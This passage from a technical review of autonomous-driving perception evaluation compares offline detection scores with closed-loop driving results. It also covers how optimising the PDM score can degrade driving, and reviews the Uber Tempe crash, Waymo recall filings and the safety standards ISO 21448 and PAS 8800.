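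Computing time limits how many events a team can test. Zhu and colleagues needed 17 seconds on one graphics card to generate each short drive with OmniDreams, compared with 0.9 seconds when they updated the car's motion but kept the recorded images. Pseudo-simulation prepares its views in advance, which takes one to two hours per scene, and any number of models can then use them.

There is much less evidence from real vehicles. Cao and colleagues state that they do not claim any correlation with real-world driving. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which transfers a driving model from CARLA to a real car, describes two obstacles. In CARLA the model receives a complete overhead view, which real sensors do not provide. The same command also produces different motion in a real car because of the car's steering, tyres and delays.

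Sensor placement also matters. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu and colleagues put a detector trained on nuScenes into a car with five differently placed cameras. Its mAP for vehicles was only 0.041, even with the correct camera calibration. Correcting for the cameras' optics, height and frame rate raised it to 0.420 without retraining. A simulated test with the wrong camera layout could therefore give a badly wrong measure of a detector's performance.

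### Changing only the detector

A closed-loop score measures how the whole car performs. To find out how much of the score is due to perception, the evaluator has to change the detector and keep everything else the same.

1. Fix the routes, the traffic settings, the tracker, the planner and the controller.
2. Drive every route with the true objects in place of detections.
3. Drive the same routes with each detector, and set the confidence thresholds by the same rule.
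4. Repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance, and compare the detectors route by route.

Suppose the car crashes on 6 of 200 routes when the planner is given the true objects, on 20 with detector A and on 14 with detector B. Switching from detector A to detector B removes 6 crashes, and perfect detection would remove 14. Better detection cannot be expected to prevent the other 6, which happen even with perfect information. Without the ground-truth run, the evaluator could not tell whether preventing detector B's 14 crashes would take a better detector or a better planner.

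The list of true objects should leave out objects that the car's sensors could not have detected. Otherwise the comparison counts missing a pedestrian behind a wall as a detector error. Repeated runs matter because some simulators are not deterministic, as Cong and Luong found in CARLA. Schreier and colleagues swapped detectors in CARLA to test which detection metrics predict driving performance.

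Swapping detectors in a simulator is a fair comparison only if rendering affects both equally. UniAD's NDS was 0.041 higher than VAD's on real images but 0.076 higher on rendered ones, because rendering lowered VAD's score more. A closed-loop comparison of their detections would therefore have given UniAD an extra advantage that it wouldn't have on real roads.

The opposite experiment keeps the detections and changes the planner. Ljungbergh and colleagues added a simple rule that uses the objects detected by UniAD or VAD. The car brakes if an object is less than two seconds ahead and within 2 m to either side, and otherwise keeps its speed. They also tested a correction step that moves each model's planned path away from where the model expects objects to be. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

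| Collisions (%) | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network's own path | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| UniAD, corrected path | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| VAD, network's own path | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| VAD, corrected path | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

For the stationary vehicle, the braking rule avoided most of the collisions using the same perception models, so the detections were good enough and the networks' planning was at fault. A team that saw only the 87.8% collision rate might have spent months improving a detector that already found the obstacle.

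The other two columns are weaker evidence about perception, because a car cannot avoid a head-on collision by braking and the rule reacts to crossing traffic only once it is directly ahead. In a separate measurement of the head-on scenario, UniAD detected the other vehicle in 97% of cases at 15 to 25 m and in 83% at 5 to 15 m. But the test was lenient because it accepted any detection that overlapped the vehicle or lay within 2 m of it, and an error of 2 m can decide whether a swerve succeeds.

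The ground-truth run is harder to do with end-to-end models. UniAD passes learned features between its modules instead of a list of boxes, so an evaluator cannot simply insert the true objects. Benchmarks often include a separate planner with perfect information as a reference. On the difficult scenes of NAVSIM's second version, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 56.6 with true objects, and DrivoR, the best camera-based model in a March 2026 ranking, scored 54.5. The two systems also plan differently, so the 2.1-point difference does not measure the effect of imperfect perception alone.

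## Which scores predict driving, and what happens when they are optimised

Driving with every candidate detector takes days, so most teams choose one by a score computed on recorded data. This works only if cars drive better with detectors that have better scores. Schreier and colleagues were the first to measure how closely detection scores correlate with driving performance, by changing only the detector in a simulated car.

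### Sixteen detectors with one planner

The experiment used 16 LiDAR detectors, made by training eight designs on data from the CARLA simulator and saving each one after 36 and 72 hours of training. With each detector, the car drove the 36 routes of Longest6, a CARLA benchmark with dense traffic and routes about 1.5 km long. The planner was always PlanT, a neural network. The simulator gave the car its lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the car needed the detector only to find other road users.

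The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and broken traffic rules. Schreier and colleagues also counted collisions separately. They compared both outcomes with five offline scores:

- average precision, with a required IoU of 0.7;
- average orientation similarity, a version of average precision that gives more credit for accurate headings;
- NDS, with a single matching limit of 1 m and no attribute error;
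- average displacement, the mean distance between the path PlanT plans from the detections and the path it plans from the true objects;
- final displacement, the same distance at the end of the path.

The last two metrics are planner-based and use the same planner that drove the car. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation. Each interval is calculated from the correlation and the number of detectors.

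| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | 95% interval | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.62–0.95 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.51–0.93 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement | 0.784 | 0.47–0.92 | 0.770 |
| Average orientation similarity | 0.742 | 0.39–0.90 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement | 0.703 | 0.32–0.89 | 0.653 |

All five scores predict driving fairly well, but 16 detectors are too few to rank the scores reliably. The intervals for NDS and average displacement mostly overlap, and they are somewhat too narrow because the 16 detectors are eight pairs, each sharing a design. The overlap doesn't prove a tie, since both correlations come from the same detectors, but it gives little reason to trust the gap of 0.07 between them. The evidence against the planner-based scores is stronger for collisions, where the gap is 0.14.

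Weighting objects by the inverse of their distance raised the correlation of mAP with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study, but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The same happened with NDS. Schreier and colleagues explain that many collisions probably happen when the detector misses something directly ahead, and that the distance weights also favour cautious cars that complete less of the route. So the best score to use depends partly on whether the evaluator wants to predict safety alone or safety and progress together.

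Schreier and colleagues warn against relying only on planner-based metrics, but their experiment tested displacement between plans, not PKL or TIP. In Li and Yang's traffic cone example, displacement rates a harmless detour as worse than a slight swerve into a cone. The result is therefore evidence against measuring how far PlanT's path moves, but it doesn't show how well a metric that compares probabilities or costs would have done.

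Schreier and colleagues computed the offline scores from logs of the same drives that produced the driving scores, so they scored each detector on the situations its own driving had led to. The public benchmark nuScenes scores every detector on one fixed set of recordings, so its scores could correlate less with driving performance.

### Three detectors with two planners

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu and colleagues compared detectors using two planners instead of one. They tested three camera detectors on a car whose cameras differed from those in the training data, both before and after correcting for the difference. Each simulated drive lasted 16 seconds, and the other road users followed their recorded paths. A drive succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, obeyed the traffic rules and did not stall.

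The two planners were PDM-Closed, which is rule-based, and Diffusion Planner, which is a neural network. The table lists the detectors in order of their mAP for vehicles.

| Detector | mAP | PDM-Closed, success (%) | PDM-Closed, collisions (%) | Diffusion Planner, success (%) | Diffusion Planner, collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR, uncorrected | 0.029 | 71.4 | 25.8 | 48.0 | 38.3 |
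| Autoware's version of StreamPETR, uncorrected | 0.204 | 76.3 | 19.9 | 59.4 | 26.9 |
| Sparse4D, uncorrected | 0.346 | 79.9 | 17.0 | 56.1 | 31.0 |
| Autoware's version, corrected | 0.405 | 82.4 | 12.7 | 58.9 | 27.2 |
| Sparse4D, corrected | 0.446 | 80.5 | 15.2 | 58.0 | 27.3 |
| StreamPETR, corrected | 0.450 | 79.9 | 15.2 | 60.7 | 25.8 |
| True objects | – | 89.7 | 6.9 | 56.8 | 29.5 |

Correcting StreamPETR raised its mAP from almost zero to 0.450, and PDM-Closed's success rate rose from 71.4% to 79.9% of drives. But the planner succeeded more often, on 82.4% of drives, with a detector whose mAP was only 0.405. The correlation between mAP and PDM-Closed's success is 0.95 across all six rows with a detector, but 0.02 across the four with an mAP above 0.3. Four detectors are too few to give a precise figure, but mAP clearly separated the very poor detectors from the rest and did not usefully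 rank the good ones.

Diffusion Planner succeeded more often with four of the six detector outputs than with the true objects. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the planner limits its own success. Differences of one to four percentage points may be partly due to chance, and detection errors may have made this planner more cautious, since it collided less often in those four cases. When the correction doubled the mAP of Autoware's detector from 0.204 to 0.405, success with Diffusion Planner fell from 59.4% to 58.9%, while success with PDM-Closed rose by six points. A score validated with one planner may therefore fail with another. Similarly, PKL's choice of frames worked much less well for Cong and Luong's braking controller than for PKL's own planner.

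### Earlier attempts to predict driving from recordings

Researchers had also found that scores on recorded data can predict driving poorly for other parts of the driving system. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA from camera images. They compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with its success rate in 25 navigation trials. In a town and weather the networks had not seen in training, the correlation was only 0.39.

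Two of the networks had similar steering errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trials while the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. These mistakes are brief, so they hardly change the average steering error over hours of driving.

Improving the test data helped more than improving the formula. Adding random disturbances to the recorded steering raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding images from two cameras angled 30 degrees left and right raised it to 0.77. Both changes test whether a network can recover when the car is off course. On the original single-camera data, the best formula, which counted how often the network confused left, straight and right, reached 0.65. Weighting errors by speed did not improve on plain absolute error.

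Codevilla and colleagues calculated these correlations after discarding the half of the networks with the worst offline scores. The low figures therefore apply to the choice developers usually face, between networks that all look reasonably good.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on the longer and harder Longest6 routes and found even weaker correlations. They proposed giving more weight to errors made when the network's predictions are uncertain. They measure uncertainty by running the network several times on the same input, each time with a random part switched off, and calculating how much the outputs vary. The resulting metric improved the correlation by over 13%. It combines several error measures using weights that they also optimised, which may account for part of the gain.

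The forecasting module has the same problem. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, drove a simulated car with eight forecasting methods and two planners. Forecast error on recorded data did not correlate significantly with driving performance. With one of the planners, larger errors tended to go with better driving.

They then measured the same forecasting error during the simulated drives, where the planner acts on the forecasts and the surrounding traffic responds. Measuring the error this way closed 77.0% of the gap between accuracy and driving performance for one planner and 70.3% for the other.

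The forecast's running time also affected driving. When the planner had to work in real time, it drove best with a forecast that assumed constant velocity and took 0.001 seconds. It scored 0.753 with that forecast, compared with 0.637 with LaneGCN, a neural network that took 0.024 seconds. When Tran and colleagues slowed the simulation thirtyfold to give the planner more time, the score with LaneGCN rose to 0.742, while the score with constant velocity barely changed, at 0.761. Neither mAP nor NDS includes running time, so both could overrate a slow detector in the same way.

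A forecaster can also be accurate on average but miss a manoeuvre another driver might make. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) therefore score both accuracy and the range of possible movements the forecaster covers. They report that this combination reflects closed-loop driving better than accuracy alone.

For complete driving systems, some offline scores predict driving much better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found no significant correlation between a system's path error on recordings and its driving score in CARLA. The NAVSIM benchmark's PDM score was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Its progress term alone reached 0.83, but its collision term reached only 0.45 because all eight systems scored close to or above 97.8% on that term.

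Even the PDM score does not reliably predict which systems drive better when their scores are almost the same. Among the five systems with the highest PDM scores, the rank correlation is 0.6. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 had PDM scores of 91.6 and 92.0, but their CARLA driving scores were 66.8 and 89.2. SafeDrive was the safest of the eight systems in NAVSIM, and the paper attributes its poor driving score to excessive caution, which CARLA penalises as slow driving. *Lao Siji* (2026) similarly reports that newer systems' NAVSIM scores are near human level but reflect closed-loop driving only weakly.

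### How large a difference has to be

A high correlation across many detectors is compatible with frequent mistakes between close rivals. Suppose a score and driving performance follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. If two detectors' scores differ by Δ standard deviations, the probability that the one with the better score also drives better is

P = Φ(r × Δ / √(2(1 − r²)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The table shows the formula's results for two of the correlations that Schreier and colleagues measured.

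| Difference in score (standard deviations) | NDS, r = 0.852 | Average displacement, r = 0.784 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 96% |
| 1 | 88% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 59% |

Under this model, the size of the difference in score matters far more than which of the two scores is used. With either score, a difference of two standard deviations almost always gives the correct ranking, while a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation is not much better than a coin toss.

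The same model explains why a correlation shrinks when an evaluator looks only at good detectors. If the scores in a group have k times the original spread, the correlation within the group is

r′ = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

The correlation falls from r = 0.852 to r′ = 0.38 when the spread is a quarter of the original. Schreier and colleagues included detectors that had completed only half of their training, which widens the spread and raises the correlation. The same score will probably be less useful to a team choosing between two fully trained detectors.

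Most of the results agree once large differences in accuracy are separated from small ones. Large differences predicted driving in CARLA and in the swaps by Zhu and colleagues. They also predicted braking decisions in Cong and Luong's tests, where clearly better detectors removed about a third of the decision loss. When detectors were nearly equal, the more accurate one did sometimes better and sometimes worse. Planning-aware metrics would be most useful for comparing near-equal detectors, but the available driving tests are too small to show whether they help there.

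The calculation assumes that nobody has tuned the detectors to raise the score. If a team does so, the score can rise without any improvement in driving, and a correlation measured on earlier detectors no longer applies.

### Driving on the wrong side without losing points

The clearest evidence on optimisation comes from planners and end-to-end models, because developers now train many of them to maximise the PDM score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu and colleagues looked for behaviour that the score does not measure.

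The first test used 42 pairs of paths in difficult NAVSIM scenes. In each pair, one path followed the route and the other kept the same speeds but ran 1.75 or 3.5 m to one side, into lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Both paths stayed on the drivable surface and avoided collisions with the recorded traffic. The shifted paths covered an average of 8.8 m against traffic, yet the mean PDM scores differed by only 0.00002.

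NAVSIM measures driving direction, but the first version of the PDM score gives it a weight of zero. If the formula had multiplied the score by this term, as it does with the collision term, the wrong-way paths would have scored 0.797 lower on average. NAVSIM's second version multiplies the score by this term.

Thresholds and the way the simulator follows a plan create other blind spots. The comfort term is pass or fail, and only 0.14% of plans on NAVSIM's main test set failed, so it rarely distinguishes a smooth plan from a rough one. Before scoring a plan, the simulator also passes it through a controller that smooths out abrupt movements. When Zhu and colleagues directly smoothed the paths from the model DiffusionDriveV2, they removed at least 70% of the jitter in heading, but the mean score changed by less than 0.01.

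They then compared published models before and after optimisation. The earlier versions had learned to imitate human drivers. Developers then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes several plans and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For the smaller version of ReCogDrive, this raised the PDM score from 0.863 to 0.905, but the driving-direction score fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and the lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802. The average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak after the controller's smoothing rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

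These changes show that a model can get a higher PDM score while performing worse on things the score doesn't measure. They do not prove that optimisation made the model dangerous, because a car with a good controller may never carry out the rough parts of a plan.

### Gains that depend on how the car follows its plan

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gains remain in closed loop by running five pairs of models on 288 short scenes with re-rendered images. In each pair, one model was trained with reinforcement learning or, in TOAD's case, searched for high-scoring paths while driving. The cars replanned every half second for four seconds.

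They compared tracking, where a controller follows the plan, with playback, where the car moves exactly along it. The table gives the PDM score of each completed drive.

| Model | Tracking, before | Tracking, after | Playback, before | Playback, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.580 | 0.798 | 0.688 | 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.628 | 0.786 | 0.690 | 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.398 |
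| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.761 | 0.854 |

Optimisation helped the first three models under tracking but seriously harmed them under playback. After reinforcement learning, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 under tracking but rose from 26 to 111 under playback.

An earlier set of playback drives shows how this can happen. 83% of the optimised Qwen-Drive's plans included a slowdown after the first half second, so most of them looked cautious on their own. But the car replaced each plan after half a second, before reaching the slowdown, and the new plan set a higher speed at that moment, by an average of 2.2 m/s. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven new plans raised the speed this way. In one scene the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s and left the road at a junction.

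When the team kept the first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from tracking to playback changed the optimised model's score by only 0.005, so the reversal depends on repeated replanning.

Tracking is the more realistic method, because real cars have controllers and cannot jump to a planned position, and all five optimised models did better under it. The reversals show that part of the gain depends on the combination of planner and controller, so a team using the planner with a different controller cannot assume it will keep the gain. They are not evidence that these models would drive worse on a road. The scenes were also unusually hard, because the benchmark had selected cases where another planner failed, and the surrounding traffic could not react.

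### Higher scores and more collisions

*Beyond the Benchmark* gives a more direct example of optimisation going wrong. Zhu and colleagues took a planner that others had trained, fine-tuned it on human driving in their own test city, and applied reinforcement learning in several ways. The open-loop score is a version of the PDM score with extra traffic rules. The closed-loop results come from the previous section's 90 four-second events, which use generated images.

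| Training | Open-loop score | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Stalls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| Fine-tuned on human driving | 0.784 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Then trained to raise the score of each plan | 0.809 | 78.1 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Then trained on simulated drives with generated images | 0.779 | 93.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Then trained on simulated drives with recorded images | 0.785 | 95.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

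Reinforcement learning on individual plans produced the best open-loop score and the worst driving. The collision rate was almost three times the original planner's, and traffic violations rose from none to 8.9% of events. Most of the score gain over the fine-tuned planner came from the comfort term, while the progress term fell slightly.

As the previous section explained, fine-tuning made the planner start each plan slightly faster than the car's current speed, and the excess builds up with every new plan. After reinforcement learning, the excess still averaged 0.70 m/s, because it barely affects the plan score.

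In the last two rows, the score is based on what the car does over several rounds of planning. In the version that needs less computation, the camera images stay as recorded, but the planner receives the speed and position that its own earlier plans would have produced. The reward also favours changes of speed within the range of human drivers. After this training, the excess at the start of each plan disappeared. Most of the improvement came from scoring the executed drive, which alone raised success from 78.1% to 94.4%.

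Zhu and colleagues also checked how well each kind of score predicts the outcome of individual events. They compared the released planner with two versions optimised for the plan score, looking only at events where one planner succeeded and the other failed. The successful planner had the better plan score in 43% of these events for one version and 49% for the other, which is no better than chance. It had the better score from the executed drives in 73% and 69% of events, respectively.

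According to *LaWanle* (2026), most post-training for end-to-end driving models still uses the weaker approach of training on recorded states, where the model's mistakes never change the situation it faces next.

The collision figures come from few events. The 12.2% figure is an average of about 11 out of 90 over three training runs. The events were also harder than ordinary driving, but all the planners were tested on the same ones, so the comparison between them is fair.

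### When score and driving improve together

Optimising an imperfect score can still improve driving. Reinforcement learning raised NoRD's PDM score from 0.738 to 0.846, and the model also got better at keeping to its lane, driving in the right direction and planning smooth paths. It improved under both tracking and playback. *When the Score Becomes the Target* offers two explanations but does not test them. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from exploiting gaps in the score. It also started with a much lower score than the other models, so it had more real faults to correct.

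Training the fine-tuned planner to raise the score of each plan increased collisions in the team's own city but reduced them on NAVSIM, from 4.4% to 3.1%. On NAVSIM, the open-loop score also improved from 0.862 to 0.880, and closed-loop success rose from 88.3% to 89.6%. The gain in score was similar in both tests, 0.018 on NAVSIM and 0.025 in the city. A small gain from optimisation is therefore weak evidence about driving until someone tests the model in closed loop.

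Adding a missing behaviour to the score can help prevent optimisation from making that behaviour worse. TOAD searched for paths that maximised the original PDM score, which omits driving direction. After one round, its top-rated path scored 0.008 higher, but the path's driving-direction score fell from 0.94 to 0.91. In a separate test with NAVSIM's second version, whose score includes direction, the search slightly improved driving-direction compliance. The two tests used different models and weights, so the direction term may not be the only cause of the difference.

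A detector trained to maximise a planning-aware metric could exploit similar gaps. Training for P-AP would not teach it to find hidden pedestrians, and training for safety-weighted recall could teach it to report cars as closer than they are. But such training can work, as it did when Corso and colleagues trained aircraft detectors with the estimated risk of each error.

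## What road crashes and safety standards show

Simulators produce only the events that someone has thought to simulate, but crash investigations and recall filings describe failures that engineers did not expect, sometimes in enough detail to follow an error from the sensors to the brakes. One of the most detailed public accounts is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents. It reconstructs a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

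### The Uber crash in Tempe

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph) at night on a dry, lit road. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 107 m away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drove on |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Drove on |
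| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and standing still, alternating | Drove on |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency but held back the brakes |
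| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |

The changes of class mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

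The braking logic then added a one-second delay in emergencies, which the software defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. Uber had introduced it because the company feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If, after that second, braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the car only slowed gently, as it was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

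The wrong predictions used up the time the car needed to stop within its braking limits. Stopping from 20 m/s within those limits takes about 42 m, with 26 m covered while the braking builds up over 1.4 seconds and 16 m at the full 7 m/s². The car was still 46 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop. At 1.2 seconds before the crash, only 22 m remained. Braking within the limits from that moment, without the delay, would have lowered the impact speed from 17.4 m/s to about 15.5 m/s. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s.

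The car could also have avoided her by slowing down, which would have given her time to leave its path. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system. Uber had switched that system off while Uber's software was driving. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the result is optimistic.

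After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian at 88 m and braked in time. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

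A detection test that ignores class would have counted the woman as detected. mAP would have counted a missed pedestrian and a false vehicle or bicycle, but with no larger penalty than if she had been standing on the sidewalk. An effort metric could have ranked the error highly if it treated the wrong class as a miss. PKL could have understated the error if the evaluator had used Uber's own planner, which did not account for people crossing there, so even correct labels might not have changed its plan much. A decision loss based on the path she actually walked would have included the collision. Finding the one-second delay would have required a closed-loop test with the car's real braking logic.

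### A towed pickup and a utility pole

Waymo's two recalls in 2024 concerned objects that its cars had detected but misjudged. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind and hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, partly in the car's lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the collision to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. The tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Nobody was injured.

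A perfect box around the pickup would not have prevented either collision. Even the forward-looking version of SDE would have missed the fault, because it uses the object's true motion. A forecasting error measured on this one vehicle would have revealed the fault, though averaging over thousands of ordinary vehicles would have hidden it. A decision loss that compared the car's path with where the pickup went would also have revealed it. The second collision shows that errors can repeat across a fleet as well as [across frames](), since all 444 recalled vehicles ran the affected software.

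The other recall followed a collision in May 2024, when a car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions:

- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
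- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- no other object nearby made the car keep clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the perception system was already weighting objects by their importance for driving, and the pole's weight was wrong. The nuScenes detection score would not have revealed the problem, because poles are not among its ten classes. A direct test would have been to insert a pole into the path of a planned stop and check whether the car changed its plan. The tester would have had to pass the pole through the perception system, because adding it to the object list with a correct damage score would have hidden the error.

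### Correct detections that the car misused

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove past before the lights went off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars have a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a waiting car could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and should move on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour but no collisions.

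PKL would be zero if the detector reported everything correctly, however bad the plan was. A decision loss would catch the error only if it penalised passing a stopped school bus. The evaluator also has to keep watching until the bus switches off its lights, because a car that stops correctly and then drives on while the lights are still on would pass a test of only its first decision.

Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened since the installation. At least one later incident had a different cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped for a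 bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Testing the car's detector would not have revealed the assistant's error.

The clearest case of a car failing to act on a correct detection happened in April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, but it "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better detection would not have helped, but a decision loss that heavily penalized entering deep water would have exposed the mistake. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

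### Closed lanes, where both kinds of failure occurred

On two days in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the May events: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

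These causes need different tests. A detector could find every cone while the car still failed to infer that the lane was closed. Badithela and colleagues' confusion matrices, which cover statements that the planner acts on, would show this failure if one of the statements were "this lane is closed". If the car recognised the closure but prioritised another hazard, the evaluator would need to compare the cost of its choice with that of the alternatives.

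Waymo updated the software in June to improve recognition and priorities. The cars still entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and stopped using freeways while it worked on a fix.

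The other recall that Waymo filed that day concerned police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. P-AP's occlusion filter could remove the officer from the test just when the car needed to retain the signal.

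### Why these cases give no failure rates

Published cases come from events that someone noticed, reported and considered serious, so errors that the planner ignored or the car recovered from rarely appear. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident, though it thought similar incidents had probably happened before (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

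The count also depends on who compiles it. NHTSA cited seven collisions with chains and gates when it questioned Waymo, and Waymo then reported nine more, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). In that filing, Waymo attributes the collisions to either how the cars detected the barriers or how they responded, without separating the two, so nobody can tell from the public record whether perception or planning was at fault.

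Waymo's 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks, when its cars were covering roughly two million miles a week by NHTSA's estimate, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate omits illegal passes the police did not see. It also divides by distance, when the relevant denominator is the number of stopped school buses the cars met, which these documents do not give. The cases also cannot establish whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, as the company says, or how its detector compares with a rival's.

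Some cases cannot yet be classified. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but struck a child, who had minor injuries. The NTSB is investigating. The collision is not evidence of a perception error until the agency establishes when the car detected the child and how soon it could have braked.

The cases do show that particular kinds of failure occur. Often the car had detected something but got its class, future motion or importance wrong, or did the wrong thing with correct information. Few of the failures involved an object that the sensors missed.

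### What the safety standards ask for

Three voluntary standards deal with such failures. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance is not good enough for the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. The distinction matters for the Tempe crash because the car's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

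Under ISO 21448, developers work backwards from harm.

1. They identify vehicle behaviour that could hurt someone, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian.
2. They look for weaknesses that could cause it and for conditions that trigger them. In Tempe, one weakness was the discarded tracking history, and the trigger was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.
3. They improve the design or restrict where and when the car may drive, as Waymo did after the flood.
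4. They test the sensing, the planning and the whole vehicle against criteria they have set in advance.
5. They search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has listed, and continue to monitor the cars after release.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, choose training and test data to match, and argue from the evidence that the component meets the requirements. The minimum detection rates in Badithela's thesis, which rise as the car gets closer to a pedestrian, are requirements derived in this way.

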